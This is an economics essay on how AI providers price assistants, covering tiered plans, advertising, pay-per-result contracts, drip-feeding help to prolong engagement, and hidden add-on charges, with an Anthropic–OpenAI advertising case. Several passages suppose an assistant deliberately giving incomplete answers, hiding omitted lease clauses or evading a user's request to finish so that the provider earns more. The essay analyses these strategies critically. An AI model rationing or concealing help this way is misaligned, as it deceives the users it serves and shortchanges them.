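Suppose an AI provider has ten customers. Eight casual users value full help at $20 a month and two professionals value it at $60. Full help costs the provider $3 per customer. A single plan at $20 attracts everyone and makes a profit of $170. Now suppose the provider adds a cheap plan that gives out help a little at a time, which raises the cost to $9 for each customer on that plan. Casual users value this plan at $18 and professionals, who need complete answers, at $25. If the provider charges $18 for it, a professional could buy it and come out $7 ahead, so the provider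 can charge up to $53 for the full plan. It then makes $72 from the casual users and $100 from the professionals, or $172 in total. The provider gains $2 even though it spends an extra $6 on each casual user to make their help worse. If the worse help cost no more than full help, the gain would be $50.

The provider limits the weak plan so that the professionals won't buy it. This is related to rationing but differs from it, because the provider earns more from the professionals immediately instead of by keeping them returning. The strategy also depends on a lack of competition. A rival selling full help at $20 would win both professionals, because each would be $40 better off instead of $7.

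Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025), in *The Economics of Large Language Models*, work out how far a provider without rivals would take this. Their users have many different tasks, but under the paper's assumptions a single number θ is enough to describe how much each user gains from better output. Ideally, the provider would improve a user's output until the next unit of quality cost as much as it was worth to them, which is θ. To earn the most, it instead stops where that unit costs

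φ(θ) = θ − (1 − F(θ))/f(θ),

where F(θ) is the share of users whose number is below θ and f(θ) is the density of users at θ. The subtracted term represents the income lost when a better cheap plan forces the provider to lower its prices for everyone higher up. It shrinks to zero for the most demanding user, who gets the ideal amount. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the provider offers nothing to users with θ below one third, who make up 56% of the total. A user at one half gets a quarter of the ideal number of tokens and half the ideal quality.

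These users know what they are buying, so the shortfall doesn't depend on deceiving them, and competition reduces it. The paper's later version, *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (2025), adds competition from free-to-download models. In *How should AI be priced?* (2026), an interview published by the Toulouse School of Economics, Smolin explains that the least demanding users then move to the cheaper alternatives, and the leading provider lowers its prices for moderately demanding users to keep them from leaving too.

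A provider may also have no reason to weaken the model in its cheap plan. *Pricing Access to Dynamic Information Services* (Zhong, 2025) models users who differ only in how quickly an answer loses its value to them. A reporter on deadline gains little from a plan that allows hours of further searching, so a time limit alone is enough to make the reporter and a patient analyst choose different plans. The provider earns most by selling them different amounts of the same service, which is designed to reach an answer as fast as possible. Zhong leaves out differences in how much users' tasks are worth, and those differences make weak plans profitable in Bergemann and colleagues' model.

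According to TSE, Anthropic's paid plans in March 2026 ranged from $20 to $200 a month and gave access to the same family of models, but differed in how much a subscriber could use them. OpenAI also varied the amount of use, but kept its advanced reasoning for the $200 plan. That restriction fits the damaged-goods account, although advanced reasoning also costs more to provide, which would justify a higher price even if OpenAI had no wish to push people to a more expensive plan.

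Advertising gives the provider another way to make a cheap plan less attractive. When OpenAI introduced ads, users could avoid them by paying for Plus or Pro, or by accepting fewer messages a day on the free plan. Ji and colleagues model a provider without rivals that chooses the quality, ads and price of every plan. Ads make its help less useful, but better help makes the ads more valuable. Under these assumptions, advertising can fund useful help for people who would otherwise get none. But the middle plans, which carry some ads, become worse than they would be under subscriptions alone. Premium users then have a poorer alternative, so the provider can charge them more for the same ad-free service.

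Ichihashi, Jeon and Kim (2026) reach a gloomier result for news sites and streaming services in *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms*. The users least willing to pay get only the lower-quality material, all of it with ads, and more profitable ads make the company invest less in quality. In their main model, an ad earns the same whatever it appears beside, and showing an article to one more reader costs nothing. But an AI provider pays for every reply, and a reply that reflects what the user wants to buy may attract a better-paying ad. Ji and colleagues therefore make assumptions that suit an assistant better, but they don't measure how much more advertisers pay when the help improves.

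### Paying for results

Payment per solved problem gives a provider the clearest reason to finish quickly, since every extra session adds to its costs and delays its income. It also suits a user with a single dispute, because the provider doesn't lose later monthly fees by resolving it. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, launched its AI agent Fin in 2023 at 99 cents per resolved conversation. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen note that several providers now promote prices based on outcomes.

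Someone then has to decide what counts as solved. Intercom counted a conversation as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped, or if they left without asking for more. The second rule meant Intercom was also paid when a customer gave up. A provider paid this way gains from an answer that looks complete, whether or not it is.

Payment by result can also make a provider withhold work it isn't sure about. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) simulates a firm whose employees use AI to produce finished work. Under token billing, with production aimed at outcomes, the firm received 38.3 correct deliveries and 61.3 defective ones. Under a contract that paid for results and made the provider liable for damage, defective deliveries fell to 2.9, but correct ones also fell, to 19.4, because the system held back work when its confidence was too low. The firm was better off with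 less help, moving from a heavy loss to a small profit. Had the assumed value per task been different, the same deliveries could have left it with a loss.

A cheaper model can be more profitable when the provider is paid by result, too. Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026), in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, consider a client who pays for a success and then leaves. Suppose the better model succeeds with probability p at a cost of c_H per attempt, and the cheaper one with probability q at a cost of c_L. On average the provider needs 1/p or 1/q attempts to get paid, so it prefers the cheaper model whenever c_L/q is less than c_H/p. In the test results they use, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61% of the time at a cost of 27.03, and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 50% of the time at a cost of 8.05. A success therefore cost about 44 with Opus and 16 with Sonnet.

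The client would need an average of 2 attempts with Sonnet instead of 1.6 with Opus. The difference hardly matters if a computer can check each attempt within seconds, and the cheaper model is then good value. But if a lawyer has to read every failed draft, the provider saves money at the client's expense. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) finds that a client can prevent this by inspecting the work, provided inspection is cheap and reveals which model the provider used.

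## How slowly can help be released before the user gives up?

A provider that sells ads or charges by usage can gain from every extra session, but only until the user gives up. Suppose an answer is worth 10 to a user, each session takes time they value at 1, and only one provider can supply the answer. The provider charges nothing and earns a little from the ads in each session. If the answer comes in the first session, the user ends up 9 ahead. If it comes in the ninth, they end up 1 ahead, so starting is still worthwhile. At ten sessions they gain nothing. The provider can therefore stretch the answer over nine sessions, even if the user understands what it is doing.

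The user may not believe the provider's promise of a fixed date, though. By the ninth session, the user can't get back the time already spent and would put up with almost ten more sessions for the same answer. The provider would then be tempted to postpone it again, and a user who foresees this may never start. Leaving the timing to chance avoids the problem. If every session has an 11% chance of producing the answer, the user waits about nine sessions on average. Each session brings an expected gain of 1.10 and takes time worth 1, so continuing is worthwhile for any user who trusts the next session's odds, however long they have already waited.

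### Why the user ends up with nothing

Hébert and Zhong (2022), in *Engagement Maximization*, prove a more general result for platforms such as Facebook and YouTube. In their model, a user can learn from the platform before making a decision. The user knows how the platform releases information, draws the right conclusions from it and can stop at any moment, but loses something by waiting. The platform knows the user's preferences perfectly and earns in proportion to the attention it gets. Before the user starts, it commits to a way of releasing information, limited only by how fast the user can absorb it. It can release a little information often or a lot rarely, but not a lot often.

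Hébert and Zhong find that the user ends up no better off than if they had decided without any information. The information is useful, but the time spent getting it exactly cancels out the benefit.

In the paper's example, a user chooses between two options that seem equally likely to be right, gaining 1 for the right choice and losing 1 for the wrong one. If users could design the information themselves, they would choose signals that are right 73% of the time and end up 0.24 ahead after accounting for the time spent waiting. The platform can send rarer signals that are right 92% of the time, but the user then waits 3.6 times as long and ends up only 0.02 ahead. Making the signals slightly rarer and more accurate would eliminate that remaining gain.

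This is also why users end up with what Hébert and Zhong call extreme beliefs. To get more attention, the platform has to teach users more than they would have chosen to learn, which leaves them more certain. Their confidence is accurate, since a user who is 92% sure is right 92% of the time, but they have spent too long becoming sure.

The platform's power depends on changing a user's mind in one large step. If beliefs can move only gradually and there are two possible answers, users stop as soon as they are sure enough, and they keep the whole benefit. Users can stop early in this way if an assistant shows steady progress, but not if it says little until it reveals the answer at the end.

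The platform doesn't need to commit in advance, because it can always offer just enough to keep the user there and so has no generous promise to break. Hébert and Zhong also consider users who can absorb any amount of information at once. For these users, the longest average stay is the value of full information divided by what the user loses by waiting one session, which gives the limit of ten sessions in the first example.

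### Dates, chances and instalments

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2022), in *Attention Capture*, work out which patterns of waiting a provider can bring about. At every point in the wait, the answer must be worth at least as much to users as the time they expect to keep waiting for it. Many patterns meet this condition, and the provider's choice among them depends on how it values attention. If each extra minute is worth less to it than the last, perhaps because users have already absorbed an advertiser's message, it does best to reveal everything at a fixed time. If each extra minute is worth more, it does best to offer a steady chance of an answer, so that some users leave early and others stay very long. Users gain nothing overall in either case.

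Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the provider can make a fixed date believable by releasing the answer in instalments. In their example, scaled up so that each session is a loss of 1 to the user, a wrong decision is a loss of 9 and the user's current plan has a one-in-three chance of being wrong. A full answer is therefore worth 3, and the user will wait three sessions for it. The first session reduces the chance of error to two ninths, the second to one ninth and the third to zero. Each session reduces the user's expected loss from a wrong decision by 1, which exactly offsets the loss from the session itself. The provider can't drag out the last step, because a user who is eight-ninths sure will give at most one more session to become certain. Since the provider can't take information back, every instalment shortens the further wait the user will accept.

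In *Getting the Agent to Wait*, Saeedi, Shen and Shourideh (2024) assume that delay reduces the value of a decision at a constant percentage rate, rather than by a fixed amount per session. Suppose an informed decision is worth twice as much as an uninformed one, and both lose value at a rate of 10% a day. The user will wait about seven days for an answer due on a fixed date, but an average of ten days for one that is equally likely to arrive at any moment. The early days of delay reduce the value most, so the chance of a quick answer more than makes up for the risk of a very slow one.

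This random release is best for a provider that is more patient than its user. A less patient provider, which cares most about attention now, does better by revealing nothing until a fixed date, then everything at once. Such a provider often does have to commit to its plan in advance.

If the user and the provider disagree about the likely answer, the provider may start with the one the user expects. Suppose a tenant is sure that the landlord broke the law, but the provider doubts it. The prospect of early confirmation gives the tenant a strong reason to wait, and the provider expects to give up little by offering it because it will seldom have to confirm the tenant's view.

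Saeedi and colleagues apply their model to lawyers who bill by the hour and to web pages built to show advertising. One example is a list of twenty actors that gives each actor a separate page and promises a surprise at number 17. The promise resembles phrases like "You'll never believe…", which OpenAI set out to reduce in ChatGPT.

### Selling knowledge that the buyer can walk away with

A provider that profits from users' attention has a reason to delay its answer, but it would lose that reason if it could charge for the answer. In the first example, the user would pay up to 9 for an answer in one session but at most 1 for an answer that took nine sessions, so a monopolist free to set a price would answer at once. Hébert and Zhong make the same point about platforms, which would give users the information they want if users could pay money for it.

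But a seller of information can't always get paid. Buyers can't judge the information before they see it, and have no reason to pay once they have. Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016), in *Selling Information*, show that the seller may do best to give part of it away and sell the rest "in dribs and drabs", because a buyer who refuses to pay for one piece loses the pieces still to come. Even so, the seller collects only part of what the information is worth, unless a third party helps with the sale.

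AI providers charge subscribers in advance, so they need this method less. It fits best where the fee doesn't rise with the value of the help. The user with the single landlord dispute, for example, pays $20 a month whether the advice saves them $100 or $10,000.

*Relational Knowledge Transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2013) models how long a master can stretch out an apprentice's training. The master could teach everything on the first day, but the apprentice has no money and could then leave without paying. The master's best plan is to teach enough for free at the start for the apprentice to produce 1/e, or about 37%, of a fully trained worker's output. After that, the apprentice hands over all their earnings in return for further lessons, and the value of what they know grows at the interest rate. At 8% a year, the last lesson comes in the fourteenth year. More patient apprentices are trained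 more slowly because they will stay for lessons that are further off.

Competition between masters doesn't necessarily speed up teaching. Garicano and Rayo consider a market with equal numbers of masters and apprentices, where each master can train only one apprentice and nobody switches after the first period. At one extreme, competition forces masters to teach everything immediately for free. At the other, in a version with at most two rounds of teaching, apprentices with savings learn faster than they would under a single master, but those without savings don't. Competition should be stronger among AI providers, since each can serve many customers and users can switch at any time.

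AI can itself be the alternative that shortens an apprenticeship. *Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) compares the value of a graduate working with AI to the value of what AI produces alone. If the graduate is worth more than e (about 2.7) times as much, the length of training doesn't change, because AI replaces only knowledge that the master would have given away at the start. As the ratio falls below that, the master has less left to sell, so training becomes shorter and may eventually not be worth offering.

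### A rival that answers in two sessions

Now suppose a rival answers the question from the first example in two sessions, and users can see this. Switching would put them 8 ahead, so they would no longer accept an offer that puts them 1 ahead. To keep them, the original provider must also answer within two sessions. If the timing is random, each session must have at least a 50% chance of producing the answer, up from just over 10%. Even users who have already started may switch. Someone three sessions into a nine-session answer would gain 4 by staying for the other six, but 8 by switching.

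Competition may push the number of sessions below two. A newcomer with no customers has a reason to answer in one session, because earning a little from each user is better than earning nothing.

If an answer is worth V and each session costs the user c, a monopolist can stretch the answer over almost V/c sessions before the user gives up. If a rival visibly answers in k sessions, the limit falls to k plus the cost of starting again with the rival, measured in sessions, and no longer depends on V. For example, if c is 1, a monopolist could spread an answer worth 100 over almost 100 sessions, but a rival would limit it to two if k and the cost of starting again add up to two sessions.

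Formal models of competition support the same conclusion. Saeedi and colleagues report that the economist Jan Knoepfle found in 2020 that senders competing for someone's attention reveal everything in the shortest possible time. *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (2019) studies two senders who choose how much to reveal to a person who must pick one of them. If attending to the information takes enough effort, both reveal as much as the person would want, because a sender who held back would lose the person's attention to the other.

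So drip-feeding can work even on users who foresee every delay, as long as the answer is worth the wait and nobody else offers it sooner. But where users can see how fast each provider is, it works only if the alternatives are weak, for example because rivals are just as slow or are hard to switch to. Users who can't compare speeds may assume that every assistant takes nine sessions, which leaves them no reason to try the one that takes two.

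### How AI help differs from the models

The users in these models know that they are still waiting for something. The tenant who was told about only four of the lease's six unusual clauses doesn't know that two are missing, so the omission gives them no reason to return unless the lease causes trouble later. To keep a rational user, an assistant has to reveal that something is missing, for instance by saying that there are two more clauses and offering to explain them.

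The tenant can then ask for both clauses at once. Users in the models can only continue or stop, but an assistant's users can also tell it to finish. To keep rationing help, the assistant would have to evade a direct request, which is much easier to notice than an incomplete first reply.

The platforms in these models also spend nothing to serve users for longer, so the theory doesn't fit a flat fee. It fits a usage price better, but users will then tolerate fewer sessions, because each one takes money as well as time. If each session takes time the user values at 1 and carries a fee of 1, a monopolist can stretch an answer worth 10 over at most five sessions.

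A real provider also doesn't know exactly what an answer is worth to each user. If half its users value the answer at 10 and half at 6, stretching it to almost ten sessions drives away the second half. The provider earns more by stopping just short of six sessions and keeping everyone. A provider that remembers past conversations could guess who will wait longer and set each user's pace accordingly. In simulations, Saeedi and colleagues found that a source that tailors information to each person can release it more slowly than one that must keep different people engaged with the same material.

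Enjoyment raises the limit, since the pleasure users get from a session makes up for some of the time they spend on it. If pleasant conversation makes up for half the time in each session, the limit doubles from ten sessions to twenty. The models end after a single decision, so they leave out repeated use, which works against the provider. A user with 30 problems a month can discover the delay on the first and take the other 29 elsewhere.

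## Why might no rival expose the practice?

A provider that answers in two sessions could advertise that its rival takes nine. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) shows why the rival's users might stay, even if the advertisement costs nothing and everyone who sees it believes it. Users who learn about a hidden cost can often avoid it and still get the low price that other users' mistakes pay for.

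Gabaix and Laibson studied add-ons, which a customer buys or puts up with after choosing a seller, such as ink for home printers. Over a printer's life, cartridges cost about ten times as much as the printer itself, but only 3% of owners in one survey said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the machine. On Hewlett-Packard's website, finding this cost from a printer's home page took more clicks than finding any other fact about the printer. Gabaix and Laibson call it shrouding when a seller hides a cost it could reveal almost for free, and unshrouding when a seller reveals it.

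### Why hiding a cost should backfire

Suppose three AI providers charge their users hidden top-ups of $2, $6 and $10 a month. Users know that top-ups exist but not how large they are, so they expect about $6 from any provider that doesn't publish its figure. The $2 provider then gains by publishing its figure. Users now expect $8 from the other two, so the $6 provider publishes too, and users can work out what the third charges. If all users reason this way, a provider gains nothing by hiding the cost.

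In 1995 the economist Carl Shapiro described another reason for firms to educate each other's customers. When supplies for a machine are overpriced, buyers go without them or waste effort looking for substitutes. A manufacturer could charge more for the machine and less for the supplies, tell buyers that the total was lower, and keep part of what buyers had been wasting. Shapiro concluded that manufacturers have "a direct incentive to eliminate even the small inefficiency" that poor information causes. The rival in the budget example, which finished the repair in one session for $3.90, profits in the same way.

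### Prices when some users are naive

Gabaix and Laibson's model has three stages:

1. Each provider sets a base price p and an add-on price p̂, and decides whether to shroud the add-on. Revealing it is free.
2. Users choose a provider. A share α of them are naive and ignore the add-on unless they see information about it. The rest are sophisticated and assume that a hidden price is as high as it can be. Anyone who expects a high add-on price can take steps now, at a cost of e, to do without the add-on later.
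3. Users see the add-on price, and those who took no precautions buy the add-on.

The add-on price can't exceed a maximum, p̄, because above that customers would quit, complain or find a last-minute way out. Avoiding the add-on in advance costs less than p̄. If any provider reveals its add-on, some naive users notice and become sophisticated about every provider.

The strength of competition also matters. Let D(x) be the chance that a user picks a provider whose offer looks x dollars better than the others. Gabaix and Laibson define μ as D(0)/D′(0), which equals the average profit per customer. If competition is so strong that a slightly better offer attracts nearly everyone, D′(0) is very large and μ is close to zero.

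Their Proposition 1 says that if α is greater than e/p̄, there is an equilibrium in which every provider shrouds, meaning that no provider would gain by changing its own choices alone. Each charges p̄ for the add-on and sets a base price of

p = c − αp̄ + μ,

where c is the cost of the basic service and the add-on costs nothing to supply. Only naive users buy the add-on. If α is less than e/p̄, there is an equilibrium in which providers reveal the add-on and charge e for it. Everyone then buys it, and the base price is c − e + μ.

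The threshold comes from comparing two prices for the add-on. A provider that charges p̄ sells it only to naive users and collects an average of αp̄ per customer. A provider that charges e sells it to everyone, because avoiding it would cost just as much, and collects e per customer. Competition forces providers to return this income through a lower base price, but when the add-on is priced at p̄, sophisticated users get the lower base price without paying for the add-on.

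### The curse of debiasing

Suppose a monthly AI plan costs any provider $20 to serve. The assistant splits up its answers, so naive users run out of messages and buy $10 of top-ups, which for now cost the provider nothing extra. Sophisticated users avoid the top-ups by wording their requests carefully and checking that each answer is complete, which takes effort worth $4 to them. Shrouding is an equilibrium because 70% of users are naive, which is above the threshold of 4/10, or 40%. Top-ups bring in an average of $7 per customer, so perfect competition (μ = 0) lowers the price of the plan to $13, provided that nothing stops the visible price from falling.

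| | Drip-feeding provider | Honest rival |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised price | $13 | $20 |
| Total for a naive user | $23 | $20 |
| Total for a sophisticated user, including effort | $17 | $20 |

The honest rival attracts neither naive nor sophisticated users. Naive users compare the drip-feeder's $13 with the rival's $20 and choose the drip-feeder. If the rival explains the top-ups to them, they become sophisticated but still choose the drip-feeder, because they now know how to get a $20 service for $17.

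A firm gains nothing by educating naive customers, because educated ones are less profitable. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing. The provider that rations help has no reason to educate them either, since it loses $7 on every sophisticated user. It would like to turn sophisticated users away, but it can't tell them apart from naive ones when they sign up.

Educating customers also costs money, and customers may think a warning applies only to the company that gives it. Some may leave the market instead of switching. A user who values the plan at $15 would buy it for $13 without thinking about top-ups, but would give it up on learning that the real choice is between paying $17 and paying $20.

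The result depends on rivals keeping their prices at $13. In the model, every provider sets its prices before users react to any advertising. If the honest rival's campaign educated everyone, the drip-feeders would lose $7 on each customer and soon have to charge more, which would make the $20 plan competitive. But other providers could then offer the same plan without paying for the campaign, so with perfect competition the honest rival would never earn back what it spent.

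Gabaix and Laibson also find that the same market can be stable with either shrouding or openness. If every other provider already reveals its add-on, a provider that shrouds can exploit only the naive users who missed the information. In the AI example, openness is stable if that information reaches more than about 43% of naive users, since the naive share then falls below 40%. Shrouding is stable too, because a provider that switches to openness on its own still has to compete with plans at $13.

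### How fast users learn

A user who buys top-ups every month may eventually work out why. Gabaix and Laibson extend their model to allow for this. Let T_S be the number of times a sophisticated user has to decide about the add-on, T_MM the number of times a naive user buys it before catching on, and T_MS the number of decisions that user makes afterwards. Shrouding is an equilibrium if α is greater than

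(e/p̄) · max(T_S, T_MM + T_MS)/T_MM.

Suppose users sign up for ten months and are offered a top-up once a month, and naive users take eight months to catch on. The share of naive users above which sophisticated users prefer the drip-feeder then rises from 0.4 to 0.4 × 10/8 = 0.5. If 70% of users are naive, top-ups bring in an average of $56 per customer, so ten months of a service that costs $200 to provide sell for $144. Sophisticated users also spend $40 worth of effort avoiding the top-ups, which brings their total to $184, so they still prefer the drip-feeder to an honest rival charging $200.

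If naive users catch on after four months, the threshold is 1.0, and the share of naive users cannot exceed that. Top-ups bring in only $28 per customer, and ten months of service sell for $172. Sophisticated users would bear a total cost of $212, so they choose the honest rival.

Frequent use therefore weakens shrouding when learning takes a fixed number of uses. The user with 30 problems a month may notice the practice within weeks. But if users never learn, the threshold stays at 0.4 however often they use the service.

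Bank customers seem to learn to avoid add-on fees. Gabaix and Laibson cite research by Sumit Agarwal and co-authors, who found that customers pay less in these fees the longer they have been with a bank. Shrouding can still survive because new naive customers arrive, old ones forget about small costs, and, most importantly in Gabaix and Laibson's view, firms invent new ways of hiding costs. AI providers change their products often enough to make what users have learned useless, even without trying to hide anything. For example, OpenAI changed how long GPT-5.2 Thinking worked at its Standard setting twice within about a month.

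### When the hidden cost is missing help

In the original model, the add-on is worth having, and the only waste is the effort sophisticated users make to avoid it. In the AI example, 30% of users spend $4 each to avoid the top-ups, an average waste of $1.20 per user. Teaching some users about the top-ups increases the waste, because more people then avoid something that costs nothing to supply. If the naive share falls from 70% to 50%, the waste rises to $2 per user.

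Drip-feeding is more wasteful, because the extra sessions use computing and take up users' time. Suppose serving these sessions costs the provider $3 of the $10 it collects from each naive user, who also loses time worth $2. The provider then gains only $7 from each naive user, so it sells the plan for $15.10. The total cost is $27.10 for each naive user and $19.10 for each sophisticated user. An honest rival charging $20 still attracts nobody, but the threshold rises from 40% to 57%. If the extra sessions cost $5 to serve, the total for each sophisticated user is $20.50, and the honest rival can win them.

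Users may also be able to avoid drip-feeding more easily, by adding "fix every error in one reply" to a request. If this effort is worth only 50 cents a month and the extra sessions cost the provider $3, the threshold drops to about 7%. Sophisticated users then bear a total of $15.60, including the effort, so a rival's $20 plan doesn't attract them. If the assistant evaded such requests, and avoiding drip-feeding took $6 worth of effort, their total would rise to $21.10 and they would leave. A provider that drip-feeds therefore has a reason to finish the job for anyone who asks.

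But naive users can also tell the assistant to finish once they have half a repair, which limits how many more sessions the provider can sell them. In the model, this easy last-minute escape lowers p̄. If it limits the top-ups to $1 and avoiding them in advance costs 50 cents, the threshold is 50%, even if the extra sessions cost nothing to serve. Drip-feeding is therefore most profitable when users don't realise that the assistant could finish at once.

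If no one can avoid the add-on, sophisticated users pay for it too. In Gabaix and Laibson's model, this does no harm overall. The plan's price falls to $10, everyone pays another $10 for the add-on, and the total is the $20 an honest rival charges. With drip-feeding, wasted computing and time raise the total to $25. A rival could attract customers at $20 by explaining this, so it would have a reason to explain it.

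These users all eventually find out what the add-on costs, but the tenant may never learn that the list of clauses is incomplete, however often they use the assistant. Getting a second opinion on the lease also takes far more effort than adding a sentence to a request.

An honest rival also can't reveal this shortfall almost for free, although the model assumes it can. Users can check the price it publishes for a top-up. But if it promises to find every clause, a worse provider can make the same promise, and the tenant can't easily tell which of them is keeping it.

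### Users who want the add-on or misjudge themselves

Add-ons can be expensive even when users aren't naive. In 2005 the economist Glenn Ellison proposed a model in which all buyers are rational, but finding out the price of an add-on takes effort. In this model, sellers use add-ons to charge more to the buyers with the highest demand. A professional who knowingly buys a $10 top-up to meet a deadline fits the model, as does a casual user who stops at the message limit. According to Gabaix and Laibson, Ellison acknowledged that high add-on prices wouldn't last once buyers could look them up with little effort. For that case, he suggested adding unsophisticated buyers to the model, who wouldn't have bought the basic product if they had foreseen the total cost.

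AI providers have sales records that could help distinguish the two explanations for assistants. If top-ups separate eager users from casual ones, someone who bought one last month is more likely than others to buy again. If top-ups exploit naive users, those users learn from buying one to avoid the next, so buyers should become less likely to buy again. For banks, the decline in fees over time supports Gabaix and Laibson's account.

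Users can also know all the prices but misjudge themselves. In the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier's account of customers with self-control problems, those who don't recognise their problem end up subsidising those who do. An AI user might plan to ask for complete answers, then accept one "if you want" offer after another. A rival's warning about top-ups would do little for this user, who already knows about them and expects to resist.

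Gabaix and Laibson's results also hold if naive users know about the add-on but underestimate how much of it they will use. That version fits usage-based pricing, where the user with 30 problems a month might expect a bill of $4.50 and get one for $13.50.

A provider has no reason to hold back help from subscribers who make the opposite mistake and overestimate how much they will use the service. DellaVigna and Malmendier's *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* describes this mistake among gym members, and AI subscribers can make it too. Someone who pays $20 a month and brings only three problems costs the provider 30 cents to help fully. Drip-feeding the help would raise that to 90 cents and might remind the user to cancel.

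### Anthropic's campaign against advertising

In January 2026, OpenAI announced ads for ChatGPT's free plan and its cheapest paid plan. On 4 February, Anthropic promised to keep ads out of its assistant, Claude. Axios' *Anthropic pledges ad-free Claude, with a Super Bowl shot at ChatGPT* (2026) reported the promise together with a Super Bowl commercial.

Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* argues that even ads kept separate from the answers would give a company a reason to get people to use its assistant longer and return more often. But it says "the most useful AI interaction might be a short one", or one that settles a request without prompting more conversation. This is close to a public warning about rationing help, but Anthropic's commercials didn't explain it. They showed assistants interrupting serious conversations with product pitches, according to TechRadar's *‘I wonder why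 Anthropic would go for something so clearly dishonest’*. Their slogan was "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude.", as quoted in Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied the same day. The advertising news site PPC Land quotes him as calling the commercials funny but "clearly dishonest", because OpenAI "would obviously never run ads in the way Anthropic depicts them". Altman also said that more people used ChatGPT for free in Texas than used Claude in the whole United States, and that Anthropic served "an expensive product to rich people". In Gabaix and Laibson's model, users who notice a warning believe it, but here users had to choose between contradictory statements from two competitors.

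Claude's daily users rose 11% after its Super Bowl ad, according to BNP Paribas figures cited in EMARKETER's *Super Bowl ad boosts Anthropic’s Claude 11%*. ChatGPT, which also advertised at the game, gained 2.7%. But Slashdot's *Anthropic's Claude Got 11% User Boost from Super Bowl Ad* notes that Claude's user base was still much smaller. If ChatGPT had more than about four times as many daily users as Claude, it gained more people.

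The rise in downloads lasted beyond the Super Bowl. Appfigures' *Claude's Super Bowl Bet Paid Off* estimates that downloads of the Claude app peaked at 225,000 on 17 February, compared with about 40,000 a day through most of 2025. Daily revenue from the app, after the app stores took their share, doubled from $270,000 to a peak of $545,000.

None of these figures shows how many people chose Claude because it had no ads. Some may simply have learned about Claude from the Super Bowl commercial. Claude's later success is even harder to attribute to the campaign. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude ranked 42nd on Apple's App Store before the commercials and reached first place around the end of February, days after OpenAI replaced Anthropic on a Pentagon contract.

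The campaign didn't drive OpenAI away from advertising. By 21 October, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. In August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) said ads help keep ChatGPT available to more than a billion people a week. Ad income supports the free plan, much as top-ups pay for the $13 plan in the AI example.

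Users whom Anthropic convinced could also stay with ChatGPT and avoid the ads, for instance by accepting fewer free messages a day. A TechRadar reporter who tried the ad-free option wasn't sure it was worth its "hidden cost" (*ChatGPT will let you ditch ads for free*). Still, some users presumably prefer this option to switching, as the curse of debiasing predicts.

But the campaign is only a partial test of the theory, since OpenAI had announced its ads and users can see them. Anthropic also offers a free plan, so unlike the honest rival in the example, it could promise users no ads without asking them to pay more. Its gains show that a company can benefit from attacking a rival's visible practice. Exposing half-finished answers would be harder, because users would first have to notice them.

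Anthropic's pledge not to run ads still stands. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) found no sign of ads or plans for them in the documents Anthropic filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public. But in February Anthropic left room to change its position, promising to be transparent about its reasons if it needed to "revisit this approach". Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* suggests that the share sale and the company's large financial commitments could test that position.

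Rejecting ads removes only one reason to prolong conversations. Anthropic earns part of its money by charging for usage, so extra sessions can still bring in revenue. Gabaix and Laibson apply their threshold to each hidden feature separately, so a company may gain by revealing one and hiding another. Companies and customers can disagree even about published features. Customers sued Anthropic over its offer of "5x or 20x more usage" on its Claude Max plans, saying it misled them about how much use they were buying. In November 2026 a US judge allowed key claims to proceed and dismissed others, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says*.

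## Do free plans and more rivals change the result?

In the $13 plan example, competition forces providers to return what they collect in hidden top-ups through a lower price. A free plan can't get any cheaper, so its provider may be able to keep the hidden income. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka (2017), in *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception*, work out when rivals would stop providers from keeping it.

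Providers in their model offer the same service, and any provider can explain all the hidden charges to every user for free. Unlike Gabaix and Laibson's sophisticated users, users in this model can't avoid the charge after choosing a provider. Let c be the cost of serving a user and a the most a provider can collect from each user in hidden charges. If the visible price can fall freely, competition pushes it down to c − a, as it did when nobody could avoid the $10 of top-ups. Providers then make no profit, and none of them gains by revealing the charge.

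A price floor is a level below which the visible price can't usefully fall, such as zero. It matters when it lies above c − a, because providers then profit from every user even at the floor.

### When providers stay silent

At the floor, a provider keeps quiet if

s(f + a − c) ≥ v − u − c,

where

- s is its share of users when all offers look equally good,
- f is the visible price, which is at the floor,
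- a is the hidden revenue per user,
- c is the cost of serving a user,
- v is what the service is worth to a user, and
- u is what the user would get from the best alternative, such as doing without.

The left side is the provider's profit from not revealing the charges, averaged over all users in the market. The right side is the most it could earn by revealing them. It would then win every user, but no informed user would pay more than v − u in total.

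Suppose a free AI plan (f = 0) brings in $6 per user in hidden revenue, costs $3 per user to provide, and is worth $4 more to users than the alternative. A provider that stays silent earns $3 on each of its own users, while one that reveals the charges earns $1 on every user in the market. Silence is therefore at least as profitable only for a provider with at least one third of the market. Two equal providers would keep the charges hidden, three would earn the same either way, and four would reveal them.

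| Equal providers | Profit from silence | Profit from revealing, if the service is worth $4 | Profit from revealing, if it is worth $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.50 | $1.00 | −$1.00 |
| 3 | $1.00 | $1.00 | −$1.00 |
| 4 | $0.75 | $1.00 | −$1.00 |
| 10 | $0.30 | $1.00 | −$1.00 |

(Profits are per user in the whole market, and the worth is what users gain over their best alternative.)

If a provider revealed the charges and asked for $5.90, informed users wouldn't buy, because the product is worth only $4 to them. The provider would have to give up $2 of its $3 margin to sell to them. If the hidden charges came to only $3.90, users would still buy after learning about them, so a provider could reveal them, charge a few cents less and take the whole market. In this model, hidden charges at the floor last only when they leave users worse off than the alternative would.

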